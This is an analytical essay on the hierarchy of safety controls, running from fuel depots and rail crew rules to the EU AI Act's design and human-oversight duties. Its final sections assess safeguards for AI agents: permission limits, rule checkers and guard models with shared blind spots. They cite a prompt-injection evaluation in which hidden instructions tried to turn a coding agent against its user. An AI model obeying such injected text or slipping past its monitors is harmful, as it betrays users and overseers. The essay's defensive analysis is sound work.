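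The Board was more lenient about the tanks. Brazier explains that the vent on Tank 912 broke up the escaping petrol and mixed it with air, which helped the vapour cloud to form. New sites, and existing sites making major changes, were to consider tank tops that would prevent this. Other existing sites only had to come as close to that design as was reasonably practicable. Rebuilding the tanks would rank above adding a trip in the hierarchy, but it is much harder at a working depot.

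### When remedies move up the ranking

The Buncefield investigation differed from an ordinary hospital investigation in several ways. The damage was enormous, the investigators were independent of the depot's owners, suitable technology was already on sale, and regulators had the power to require changes. The Board expected regulators to treat its recommendations as the minimum needed to comply with the law and to agree a timed plan for each site. If an operator could not bring the walls and drains that contain a spill up to the full standard, it had to show why that was impracticable. Because Buncefield is a single case, we cannot tell which of these conditions mattered most.

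Comparisons with other places suggest that a regulator's insistence matters. *Buncefield progress fuels debate*, a Process Engineering trade article from about five years after the accident, reports that the American standard on overfilling still did not require an automatic system independent of the ordinary controls. American firms could read the same accident reports as British ones, but the British regulator was not asking them for a plan. They also had not had the explosion, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The South African plants provide similar evidence. Their regulations contained a hierarchy, but Rikhotso and colleagues note that the labour department had published no guidance on how its inspectors judge what is reasonably practicable.

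Regulators can also push a site to install more engineered safeguards than it needs. A critic in the Process Engineering article accuses the British authorities of "gold-plating" their requirements and of putting compliance with standards ahead of the actual risk. The Board had tried to avoid this by calling automatic protection a starting point, with the required reliability depending on each site's operations and neighbours. The operator of a small, remote depot could therefore justify a less demanding system, but may find it simpler to install what the guidance describes than to argue for an exception.

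Remedies can move up the hierarchy without a disaster or an order when a suitable device is already on sale. The Danish coordinators persuaded sites to adopt lifting aids and similar equipment five times, and Ajslev and colleagues never saw anyone refuse such a device. In the mental-health trust, one of the few measures at the top of the scale combined a new policy with phone lockers, so that staff no longer used their phones at work. Neither study reports what these measures cost, so attributing their success to price is an inference. The *Action hierarchy tool*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, warns that stronger solutions are often harder to engineer. A ward that can buy a locker or a site that can hire a hoist avoids that difficulty.

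## Whether new engineered safeguards lead to fewer people

A firm that installs a device to guard against a worker's mistakes then has to decide whether it still needs the worker. The hierarchy of controls recommends the device, but it covers the second decision only where the worker is also the one in danger, like the operator of a power press. Firms often treat the two decisions as one, because the device makes the worker look unnecessary and the wages saved can help pay for the device.

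### Adding a device and removing a person

The petrol tank from the earlier example shows why the two steps need separate assessments. Its operator misses one alarm in ten, and its independent trip fails on 0.5% of demands.

| Safeguards | Overflows per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Operator and trip | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| Trip only | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |

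A manager who installs the trip and removes the operator can truthfully report that the tank is 20 times safer than before. But keeping the operator would have made it ten times safer still, and without the operator the tank misses the firm's target of one overflow in 10,000 years.

The operator may become less careful once the trip is installed. If they start to miss half the alarms, the tank with both safeguards overflows 0.00025 times a year, and removing the operator only doubles that. The value of keeping the operator therefore depends on how well they work alongside the trip. The calculation also leaves out the operator's other work, such as noticing a leaking pipe.

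Firms have a financial reason to remove the operator, because an engineered safeguard is mostly a one-off expense, while a person has to be paid every year. Suppose the trip costs $2 million, plus $100,000 a year to maintain, and the operator's post takes five people to staff around the clock at $100,000 a year each. If the firm keeps the post, the trip only adds to its costs, but closing the post saves $400,000 a year after maintenance and recovers the purchase price in five years.

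This incentive can help safety, since a firm that could not save on wages might never buy the trip, and the trip alone is much better than the operator alone. But the firm saves the same amount whether or not the trip does everything the operator did, so it has little financial reason to look for what the trip misses.

### A train that brakes by itself

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal near Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people, including the commuter train's driver, and ambulances took 102 injured passengers to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that the driver missed the signal because he was texting. Its report, *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*, also lists the lack of positive train control as a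 contributing factor.

Positive train control (PTC) uses computers, radios and satellite positioning to track a train, and brakes it automatically if the driver fails to. It would have stopped the Metrolink train before the signal. A person would have had very little time to do the same. According to Trains' *A decade after Chatsworth wreck, risk of ‘tragic’ accidents remains*, the train entered a curve at about 43 miles an hour after passing the signal and collided 21 seconds later.

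The Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013) recounts that the NTSB had been asking for such a system since 1970. A month after Chatsworth, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring it. Railroads were still struggling to install it ten years later and finished only at the end of 2020. Most estimates of the total cost are well above $10 billion.

The investigators wanted PTC in addition to the driver. ISHN's *NTSB*, a trade-press report on the findings, quotes the Board's chair, Deborah Hersman, calling PTC a "safety redundancy" that would save lives even when operators break rules or make mistakes. It also reports that the driver had previously let unauthorised people into the cab and let them operate the train. A second person in the cab is a safeguard only if they have a job there and know how to do it.

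### The second person in the cab

American train crews were shrinking long before PTC, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Most freight trains still have a driver and a conductor. The conductor is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Large freight railroads have argued that PTC makes a conductor in every cab less necessary.

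In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, proposed requiring trains to have at least two crew members. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe and that automation would reduce human error. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum. In April 2024 the FRA issued a rule that requires two-person crews by default.

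The rule has exceptions. A large railroad can run a train with one person if it submits a risk assessment and convinces the FRA that this is "as safe or safer" than using two. Smaller railroads can continue one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, by notifying the FRA and meeting certain conditions. One condition is that the train has an alerter, which replaces one thing a second crew member would have done. It sounds an alarm if the driver does nothing for a set time, and then applies the brakes.

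Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on 11 August 2026 (*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, 2026). The majority reviewed whether the FRA had acted reasonably, so the judgment does not establish that two people are safer than one.

The FRA mainly argued that PTC covers only part of the conductor's job. PTC is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through wrongly set switches. The FRA identified eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. PTC also has outages and malfunctions, and sometimes fails to start.

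Other evidence came from people who had worked on trains or dealt with them in emergencies. A conductor can set hand brakes, help to clear a crossing when a stopped train is blocking an ambulance, and tell firefighters what the cars contain. One former driver described a young child on the track who did not respond to the horn and bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and the driver credited him with saving the child's life.

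The railroads replied that the FRA had no data showing one-person crews to be less safe. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, agreed that the evidence was too weak. The FRA had cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022, but it had not linked the rise to crew size or identified any accident caused by having one person instead of two.

The best-known accident to which a small crew may have contributed happened in 2013 at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew's size had contributed. In a crash in North Dakota later that year, a larger crew helped keep an oil fire from spreading, but the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) wrote in 2019 that one person with a good emergency plan could have managed a similar response.

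Branch is right that these facts do not show how many accidents a second person prevents. The rise in human error came while railroads were bringing PTC into service, which suggests that many accidents caused by human error are of kinds PTC was never meant to stop. That counts against treating PTC as a full replacement for a crew member, but it does not show that a conductor would have prevented those accidents. The testimony is better evidence that conductors do useful things PTC cannot, although it does not establish how often.

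The two sides also disagreed about the rule's cost. The FRA estimated it at $6.6 million over ten years, leaving out the wages of second crew members because railroads could avoid those by applying for an exception. The railroads said that lost savings on wages were the largest cost. The majority replied, fairly, that the railroads had produced no estimate for this version of the rule. But the FRA told the court that it expected two people to remain the norm. If so, some of those wages are a cost of the rule, and the FRA's estimate greatly understates the cost of the second person.

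The rule remains in force, and no appeal appears to have followed. The drivers' union, BLET, credits the Trump administration with defending it in court even though the FRA was otherwise cutting regulation. Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025) reports a policy of removing ten regulations for each new one. The FRA could still reverse its position again through a new rulemaking.

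### One pilot awake while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers want to use automation to let one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps. Large airliners need at least two pilots, and very long flights carry extra ones so that the crew can take turns to rest. Flying the cruise with one pilot at the controls could reduce the number needed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout.

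Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on published research, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Under the arrangement in the experiments, the resting pilot was away from the cockpit for up to two and a half hours.

One problem is that a pilot alone in the cockpit has no colleague watching for signs of illness or confusion. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation as well as another pilot does. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but would usually notice later than a pilot in the next seat, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

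Pilots also check each other's decisions. In one simulator session, a pilot dealing alone with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no way to replace the second pilot's check on all of them.

A sleeping pilot also takes time to become useful. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, and a pilot who wakes to an emergency may start helping while still groggy. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act sensibly. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. The pilot at the controls may also be struggling to stay awake. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported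 high levels of fatigue during the solo period.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted solo period. But the experiment was small, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment therefore did not test the hardest case, in which a fire starts while one pilot is still resting.

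The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. The study therefore shows that nobody has demonstrated equal safety, but it does not show that one pilot would be less safe with the best available equipment. The study presents the researchers' opinion and is not an official EASA position.

EASA has not approved the idea. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 before the study was published. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further than the researchers, arguing that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot replace one of them without compromising safety. Pilots'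 jobs depend on the outcome, just as railroads' wage costs do in the crew dispute.

The expected savings are less clear than the incentive suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected the change to require spending on automation, procedures and training, with no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of carrying fewer pilots on long flights, though manufacturers may expect the limits to change.

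### What the second person covers, and who has to prove it

A device can replace the second person more easily on a train than on an aircraft, at least as protection against the remaining operator collapsing or falling asleep. An alerter can stop a train, and stopping is usually safe, though someone may still have to secure the train or clear a crossing. An aircraft has to keep flying until somebody lands it. An autopilot can hold it steady for a while, but a sleeping pilot must then wake up and take over.

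A firm that wants to remove a worker should list everything that person does, including when the new device is out of order, and say what will take over each task. Sometimes the list will be short. No party to the American case asked for a return to five-person crews, and a rule protecting every job in a 1960s train crew would have been expensive, with little obvious benefit.

When the list is long and the evidence is thin, the result may depend on who has to prove their case. The FRA had no reliable statistics on the safety of one-person crews in either 2019 or 2024. In 2019 it treated this as a reason not to require a second person, but in 2024 it made large railroads show that they could do without one. The FRA gave other reasons for the change, such as longer trains and doubts about PTC, but the evidence had changed much less than the burden of proof.

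Better statistics may not settle the question soon. Major accidents are rare, and all the large American railroads use crews of at least two on their main lines, so there is no comparable one-person service. Whichever side has to prove its case will therefore find it difficult.

There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the firm, because it chooses the technology, can run trials and keeps the savings, while passengers and people living near the line bear much of the risk. But if the standard of proof is too high, firms will keep paying for people who add little safety. The railroads called the FRA's test "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", though the majority found that they had not supported this claim. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that one-person crews have already been operating safely. Most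 of that experience comes from smaller railroads, so it is weak evidence about a train nearly three miles long. The rule offers a way to learn more, because a railroad that wins special approval must report its safety data every year.

Regulators do not always require companies to keep as many people in safety roles. In June 2026 the railroad CSX was planning fewer human track inspections after the federal government granted a waiver, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). The outlet is openly partisan, and argues that automated inspection would improve safety most if railroads used it alongside human inspectors. It is likely right if the inspectors find defects that the machines miss. If both mostly find the same defects, the railroad might prevent more derailments by having the inspectors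 repair track instead.

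## How AI law ranks design measures and human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk through design, but however safe the design, people must also be able to oversee the system while it is running. The Act therefore combines a version of the hierarchy of controls with a compulsory human safeguard of the kind that the hierarchy ranks low. It has no exemption like the one for American railroads, which can run a train with one person if they convince the regulator that this is as safe as using two.

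High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a software firm (the provider) sells a bank (the deployer) a system that decides on loan applications. One hazard is that the system refuses loans to people who would have repaid them.

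### Three steps in a loose order

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to act on them until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Under Article 9(5), in the official text that appears as the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must ensure three things when it chooses its measures:

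1. It eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for the risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

At the first step, the software firm could drop a misleading variable from its model, or let the system approve loans but never refuse them. At the second, it could make the software hold back any refusal the model makes with low confidence. At the third, it would tell the bank that the system is less accurate for applicants with short credit histories.

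The order of measures in Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act closely resembles the one in machinery and medical device standards, which call for designing a hazard out, then guarding against it, then warning about it. Yet *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, states that Article 9 sets no priority among measures. That is nearly right as a literal reading, because the provider must ensure all three and no sentence requires it to try them in order. But the second step covers only risks that the provider cannot eliminate, which implies that it comes after the first. No similar wording places the second step before the third, since the deployer must be given information in any case. Article 9(5) therefore puts design first but does not clearly rank controls above warnings.

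The Act also differs from the machinery model in what can count as a control. It does not define "mitigation and control measures", so a control could be a bank clerk who checks refusals rather than a physical object like the guard on a press. The machinery model also counts some automation as a control. ELOT's *prEN ISO 12100*, a draft of the machinery standard from the Greek standards body, lists automatic loading and unloading among the design measures, ahead of guards, because it keeps hands away from the machine. But automating more of the loan process is not in itself an improvement, because the automated decision is the hazard.

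Article 9(3) limits these requirements to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the bank gives each loan officer 400 cases a day, the provider can do little beyond stating how long a proper review takes.

### The dispute over "as far as possible"

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* that this requirement was unworkable because a provider can always take one more precaution and the phrase sets no limit.

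Fraser and Bello y Villarino drew their main evidence from medical devices, where EU law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Device law now defines the phrase so that a manufacturer need not make a reduction that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI proposal left that definition out. In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical-device standard that let manufacturers weigh cost. Once the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. A rule is a poor basis for trust if firms obey it on paper while hiding their real reasoning, though Fraser and Bello y Villarino grant that strict wording may discourage firms from resolving every doubt in their own favour.

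The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and the final Act uses that wording. It is not obviously laxer, because a measure can be technically feasible but very expensive. The surrounding text relaxes the requirement more. Providers need to look only for "reasonably foreseeable" risks, their measures have to be "appropriate and targeted", and Article 9(3) excludes risks that they cannot reasonably reduce. But the legislators did not adopt Parliament's wording that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, or its proposal to weigh measures against a system's benefits.

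Lawyers consequently disagree about whether cost counts. Some think the final text allows an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable risk to the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable", which excuses a firm only from precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had suggested the same test as a compromise. Suppose that retraining the loan model would cost €300,000 and prevent harm worth €100,000:

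| Reading of the design step | Must the firm retrain the model? |
|---|---|
| As far as possible, ignoring cost | Yes |
| As far as technically feasible, read literally | Yes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Yes, unless three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate |
| Ordinary comparison of costs and benefits | No |

The example makes the choice look simpler than it is, because there is no agreed monetary value for an unfair refusal. "As low as reasonably practicable" seems the most defensible test. A literal reading of "technically feasible" would bring back the problem of where to stop, while an ordinary cost-benefit comparison gives those words little weight.

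The answer affects how much work is left for people. If the firm can stop improving the model early, more wrong refusals will reach the bank's loan officers. The firm saves money on design while the bank pays for the human safeguard, unless the bank notices and demands a better product or a lower price.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a separate requirement for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and foreseeable misuse.

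The provider can meet the requirement with measures it builds into the system, measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the loan example, the provider could build in a screen that shows the reasons for a refusal and a button that suspends the system. The bank could carry out a measure the provider identifies, such as having a senior officer review every refusal above a certain sum. Both types of measure must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates.

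Article 14 also lists what the overseer must be able to do. They should understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's decisions, and to stop it safely.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. Separate checks matter because a second checker who trusts the first adds little.

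The deployer, here the bank, has other duties under Article 26. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. According to VDE, it must also carry out the oversight measures and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. These are administrative controls that depend on how the bank is managed, so the software firm cannot build them into its product.

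### Where oversight fits in the three steps

The Act does not assign human oversight to any of the three steps in Article 9(5), and different parts of oversight fit different steps. The suspend button and the explanatory screen belong to the first step, design and development. A loan officer who catches a wrong refusal is controlling a risk that the design did not eliminate, which is the second step. The officer also needs instructions and perhaps training, which belong to the third.

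Oversight as a whole fits the second step best, because the button and the instructions do nothing until somebody uses them. Calling the button a design measure would rank it too high. On the British nuclear regulator's list, the button would come third of four, with engineered equipment that a person has to activate. If the software holds every refusal until an officer approves it, the hold is an engineered safeguard but the officer's review is not, as with the prescribing software that waited for a pharmacist.

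Under Article 14, human oversight should address risks "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. This wording hints at a ranking, with oversight as a backstop. But "in particular" does not mean "only", and the duty still applies when little risk remains. Article 14 also does not rank measures built into the system above those that the deployer carries out.

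The most natural reading of the two articles is that design comes before oversight in reducing risk but cannot replace it. On this reading, the firm may not use its loan officers to excuse a needlessly inaccurate model, or the model's accuracy to excuse leaving out the means of oversight. A nuclear designer has more freedom, since automatic protection can make a particular operator action unnecessary. No court has tested this reading of the Act, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

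### A draft standard with an explicit hierarchy

A technical standard may clarify the ranking that Article 9 leaves vague. The European standards bodies are writing several standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

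The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 version, has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control", with a subsection on applying it. In February, VDE described a three-stage hierarchy of inherently safe design, then protective measures, then user information and training, with the third stage used only as a last resort. This would settle the question that Article 9(5) leaves open, by ranking a protective measure above a warning. However, VDE's description predates the May draft, and the wording may change again before publication.

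VDE does not put human oversight at any of the three stages. It treats oversight as one of several areas in which controls are mandatory, alongside data quality, logging and cybersecurity. The May draft refers to a companion standard for the requirements on oversight, and that companion now has a separate part on the subject, prEN 18229-3. Its contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, include several topics familiar from process safety:

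- how quickly a person has to react;
- what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible;
- overload of the people in charge;
- limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight;
- tests for automation bias.

A limit on the risk that providers may leave to a deployer's staff would resemble the fuel industry's cap on how much risk reduction a firm may credit to an operator who responds to an alarm. For identification at a distance, the draft also covers technical means of preventing the system from releasing a match that nobody has reviewed, which act as an interlock to ensure that a human check happens.

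The risk-management draft requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk, so two firms could both follow it and tolerate quite different numbers of wrongly refused loans. It also defines the "state of the art", which providers have to take into account, as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered a similar definition circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. If most providers relied on a human reviewer where a better design was possible, that reliance could come to count as good practice.

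The draft standard has been slow to arrive. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finalised it in December and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, says the enquiry began on 7 May 2026, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, and lists the standard as not yet harmonised. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German enquiry period as 11 September to 11 November.

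The EU has meanwhile postponed the rules themselves through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law from a non-profit concerned with AI risk, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. If the standard appears on schedule, a firm that sells loan software will have about eight months to adapt to it before the requirements apply.

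### More human control or less reliance on people

Article 14 scales oversight with risk, as does much guidance on AI. For example, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate how much the AI influences a decision and how serious an error would be, taking into account the error's likelihood and how easily someone could detect it in time. A matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk, which determines the human role.

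| Use of AI | Influence of the AI | Consequence of an error | Risk | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan approval | High | High | High | In command: a loan officer makes the decision, with AI as an adviser |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium to high | In the loop: staff review each prediction before acting on it |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low to medium | On the loop: staff monitor the system and step in if something goes wrong |

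The cases illustrate the method but do not test it, because Kandikatla and Radeljić give no error rates for any of the three arrangements. Their framework therefore shows how to assign a human role, but not whether that role reduces harm.

Safety engineers seem to advise the opposite. As the possible harm grows, they require a lower probability of failure, and people alone soon cannot meet that requirement. The fuel industry's cap on credit for operators and the nuclear half-hour rule both limit how far a firm may rely on people.

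The two kinds of advice mostly concern different questions. Kandikatla and Radeljić ask how much authority an AI system should have over a decision. Safety engineers ask how much of the necessary risk reduction a firm may rely on a person to provide. A bank can give its loan officers the final say and still assume they will miss some of the system's mistakes.

Suppose the loan system would wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year without checks, and the officers catch nine in ten of these errors (a rate borrowed from the fuel depots for illustration). About 100 people a year would still be wrongly refused. If the bank can accept no more than one, it needs a design that makes only ten such errors a year, of which the officers can catch nine. The stricter target is a reason to keep the officers, but nearly all the extra safety has to come from the design.

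Putting a person in command can resemble a measure from the top of the hierarchy, because it replaces a system that can issue a wrong decision with a less hazardous one that can only advise. The officer may also know about a recent change of job that the model has missed. This works only if the officer really decides. An officer who approves every recommendation leaves the decision to the system, whatever the bank's organisation chart shows. An officer who does decide brings human errors and prejudices, so the bank should compare the new risks with the old, as it would with any substitution.

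The advice does conflict when a firm uses oversight as a reason to spend less on design. The firm can then describe a system as under strong human control when the main safeguard is a busy reviewer. Article 9(5) should prevent this, but how well it does so depends on what "technically feasible" comes to mean.

The advice also conflicts when a person has no time to act. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies, but would still have a person confirm or control safety-critical manoeuvres by self-driving cars, including collision avoidance. A car that has to brake within a second cannot wait for confirmation, so safety engineers would be right to automate the braking. People can still control the car earlier, by deciding where and how fast it may drive and what tests it must pass first.

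## Whether safeguards for AI earn the rank of engineered controls

Software that holds back a doubtful loan refusal is an engineered safeguard, but safety engineers don't trust a device merely because it is automatic. The trip on the petrol tank ranked above the operator because it was simple enough that engineers could list the ways it might fail, because technicians could test it and knew roughly how often it failed, and because it did not depend on the equipment it backed up. An automatic safeguard for an AI system may have all these properties or hardly any.

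Take an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. A firm uses one to maintain its software, and the hazard is that the agent deletes the database of customer orders. The firm could add:

- a fixed permission limit, so that the agent's account has no right to delete the database;
- a conventional program that checks each command against written rules, for example rejecting any that would delete more than 100 orders;
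- a guard model, which is a second AI model that reads each command and judges whether it is dangerous.

| Property | Permission limit | Conventional program | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | High, though a large firm has many such settings to manage | Falls as the rules multiply | Low, since nobody can list all the ways it fails |
| Testability | Try the forbidden action | Test each rule | Test a sample of cases and hope that new ones are similar |
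| Known failure rate | Very low if the setting is right | Low for what the rules cover, unknown for the rest | Measurable, but only for cases like those in the test |
| Independence | High if the agent can't change the setting | High if the program doesn't rely on the agent's own account | Doubtful if both models learned from similar data |

The permission limit is the closest of the three safeguards to a fixed guard on a press. It works however badly the agent reasons, and when it fails, it is usually because someone set it incorrectly.

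A conventional program can also support a strong safety argument. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes such an argument for road vehicles, where an AI component may give a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. A separate, verifiable monitor detects the failure and puts the vehicle into a safe state, so the safety case no longer depends on the AI component being right. This works only for failures that the monitor can recognise. For the loan system, a program could check that every refusal comes with a reason, but the bank needs the model because no short rule picks out the applicants who would have repaid.

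Guard models are attractive because they can handle cases that nobody has written a rule for, but they are complex. Britain's nuclear regulator normally assigns a high failure probability, 0.1 to 0.3, to a safeguard that uses complex technology, and it is hard to see why a guard model should start with a lower one.

### Turning a rule into a block

Unlike machine guards, the first two safeguards are cheap. Hillel Wayne's *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)* applies the occupational ranking to a mistake Wayne made as a junior developer. With one window connected to the company's live system and another to a local copy, Wayne ran a command in the wrong one and had to restore the live database from a backup.

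The company could have told junior developers not to connect to the live system. That is an administrative control, and somebody in a hurry will forget it. Never giving juniors the access keys would enforce the same rule with an engineered control. By Wayne's test, a control is administrative if people have to make an effort to follow it and engineered if they have to make an effort to break it.

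At a later job, Wayne's team had a rule against releasing new software at busy times. They added a line to the release script that made it stop with an error during those hours. People could still override the check, but the team no longer relied on anyone remembering the rule.

Wayne's admittedly half-formed explanation is that a hydraulic press lets a hand in by default, so a firm has to build something to keep it out. In software, people and programs can do only what a programmer has made possible, so taking away a dangerous power may need only a small change. Cost is then a much weaker reason to rely on procedures than it is on a building site.

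The saving applies to rules that a program can check, such as rules about who may act, when, and on how many records, but not to a rule like "Do not refuse a good applicant." Blocks can also do harm. Wayne points out that strict access rules could slow an engineer fixing an urgent fault, and cites a talk by Lorin Hochstein on Netflix outages that began with software meant to protect the system.

Some blocks offer little protection. A developer who presses "y" all day to confirm deletions on a practice copy will press it on the live database too. Wayne prefers a box in which the developer must type the database's name, because if they typed the practice copy's name out of habit, the live database would not be deleted.

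### A guard with the same blind spots

Suppose an AI model makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A guard model checks every decision and misses 5% of errors. If the guard's misses are unrelated to the causes of the first model's errors, 50 wrong decisions get through, or 0.05% of the total.

Now suppose the two models were trained on similar data and share some blind spots, a common-cause failure like the one that disabled both the alarm and the trip in the tank example. Of the 1,000 errors, 579 are of kinds the guard cannot detect, and it misses 5% of the other 421. It therefore misses 60% of the errors, letting through 600 wrong decisions, or 0.6% of all decisions.

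| Safeguards | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Independent guard | 50 |
| Guard with shared blind spots | 600 |
| Two guards, both with those blind spots | 580 |
| Guard with shared blind spots, plus a separate check that catches half of what remains | 300 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern is the same as with the tank's shared switch. Adding a second safeguard of the same kind barely helps, while adding a mediocre check that fails for different reasons halves the remaining errors.

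They also show how a firm could fool itself. If it tests the guard on mistakes its staff made up, the guard may well miss only 5%, and the firm will expect 50 wrong decisions instead of 600. It needs the guard's miss rate on the first model's own errors. To measure that, the firm has to find those errors some other way, which is expensive and may be the work it bought the guard to avoid.

Published tests rarely report how often a safeguard misses attacks that have already fooled the model, but one allows a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which testers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read, to try to turn the agent against its user. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running in OpenAI's agent Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent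 had full access and 5.83% when Codex reviewed actions automatically. If the review was the only relevant difference, it let through about three in ten of the attacks that had already fooled the model.

That estimate deserves some caution, because a competitor paid for the test and OpenAI had already released a newer version of its review system. The results for Anthropic's own models are better but are weaker evidence of the guard's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded without one, which left it almost nothing to catch.

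### The York ranking

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York have proposed a tentative five-step hierarchy of controls for AI in their white paper *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, announced on 20 December 2024 (University of York, *New white paper*, 2024). No later version seems to have appeared. Controls outside the model come first, provided that engineers can assure them by conventional methods. Human control comes third and changes inside the model come fourth, though the researchers call the order of those two debatable.

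The agent's permission limit and a simple checking program both fit the top step well. A guard model does not fit because, although it is outside the model it checks, engineers can't assure it by conventional methods. Training the agent to refuse destructive requests would change the model itself.

Ranking that kind of change so low departs from the ordinary hierarchy, which puts changing the hazard itself above adding a barrier, and from the AI Act, which likewise puts design and development first. It probably ranks low because nobody can verify the change well enough. A chemical plant that halves its stock of solvent can weigh what is left, whereas a developer who retrains a model can test it on many examples but cannot show that the dangerous behaviour has gone.

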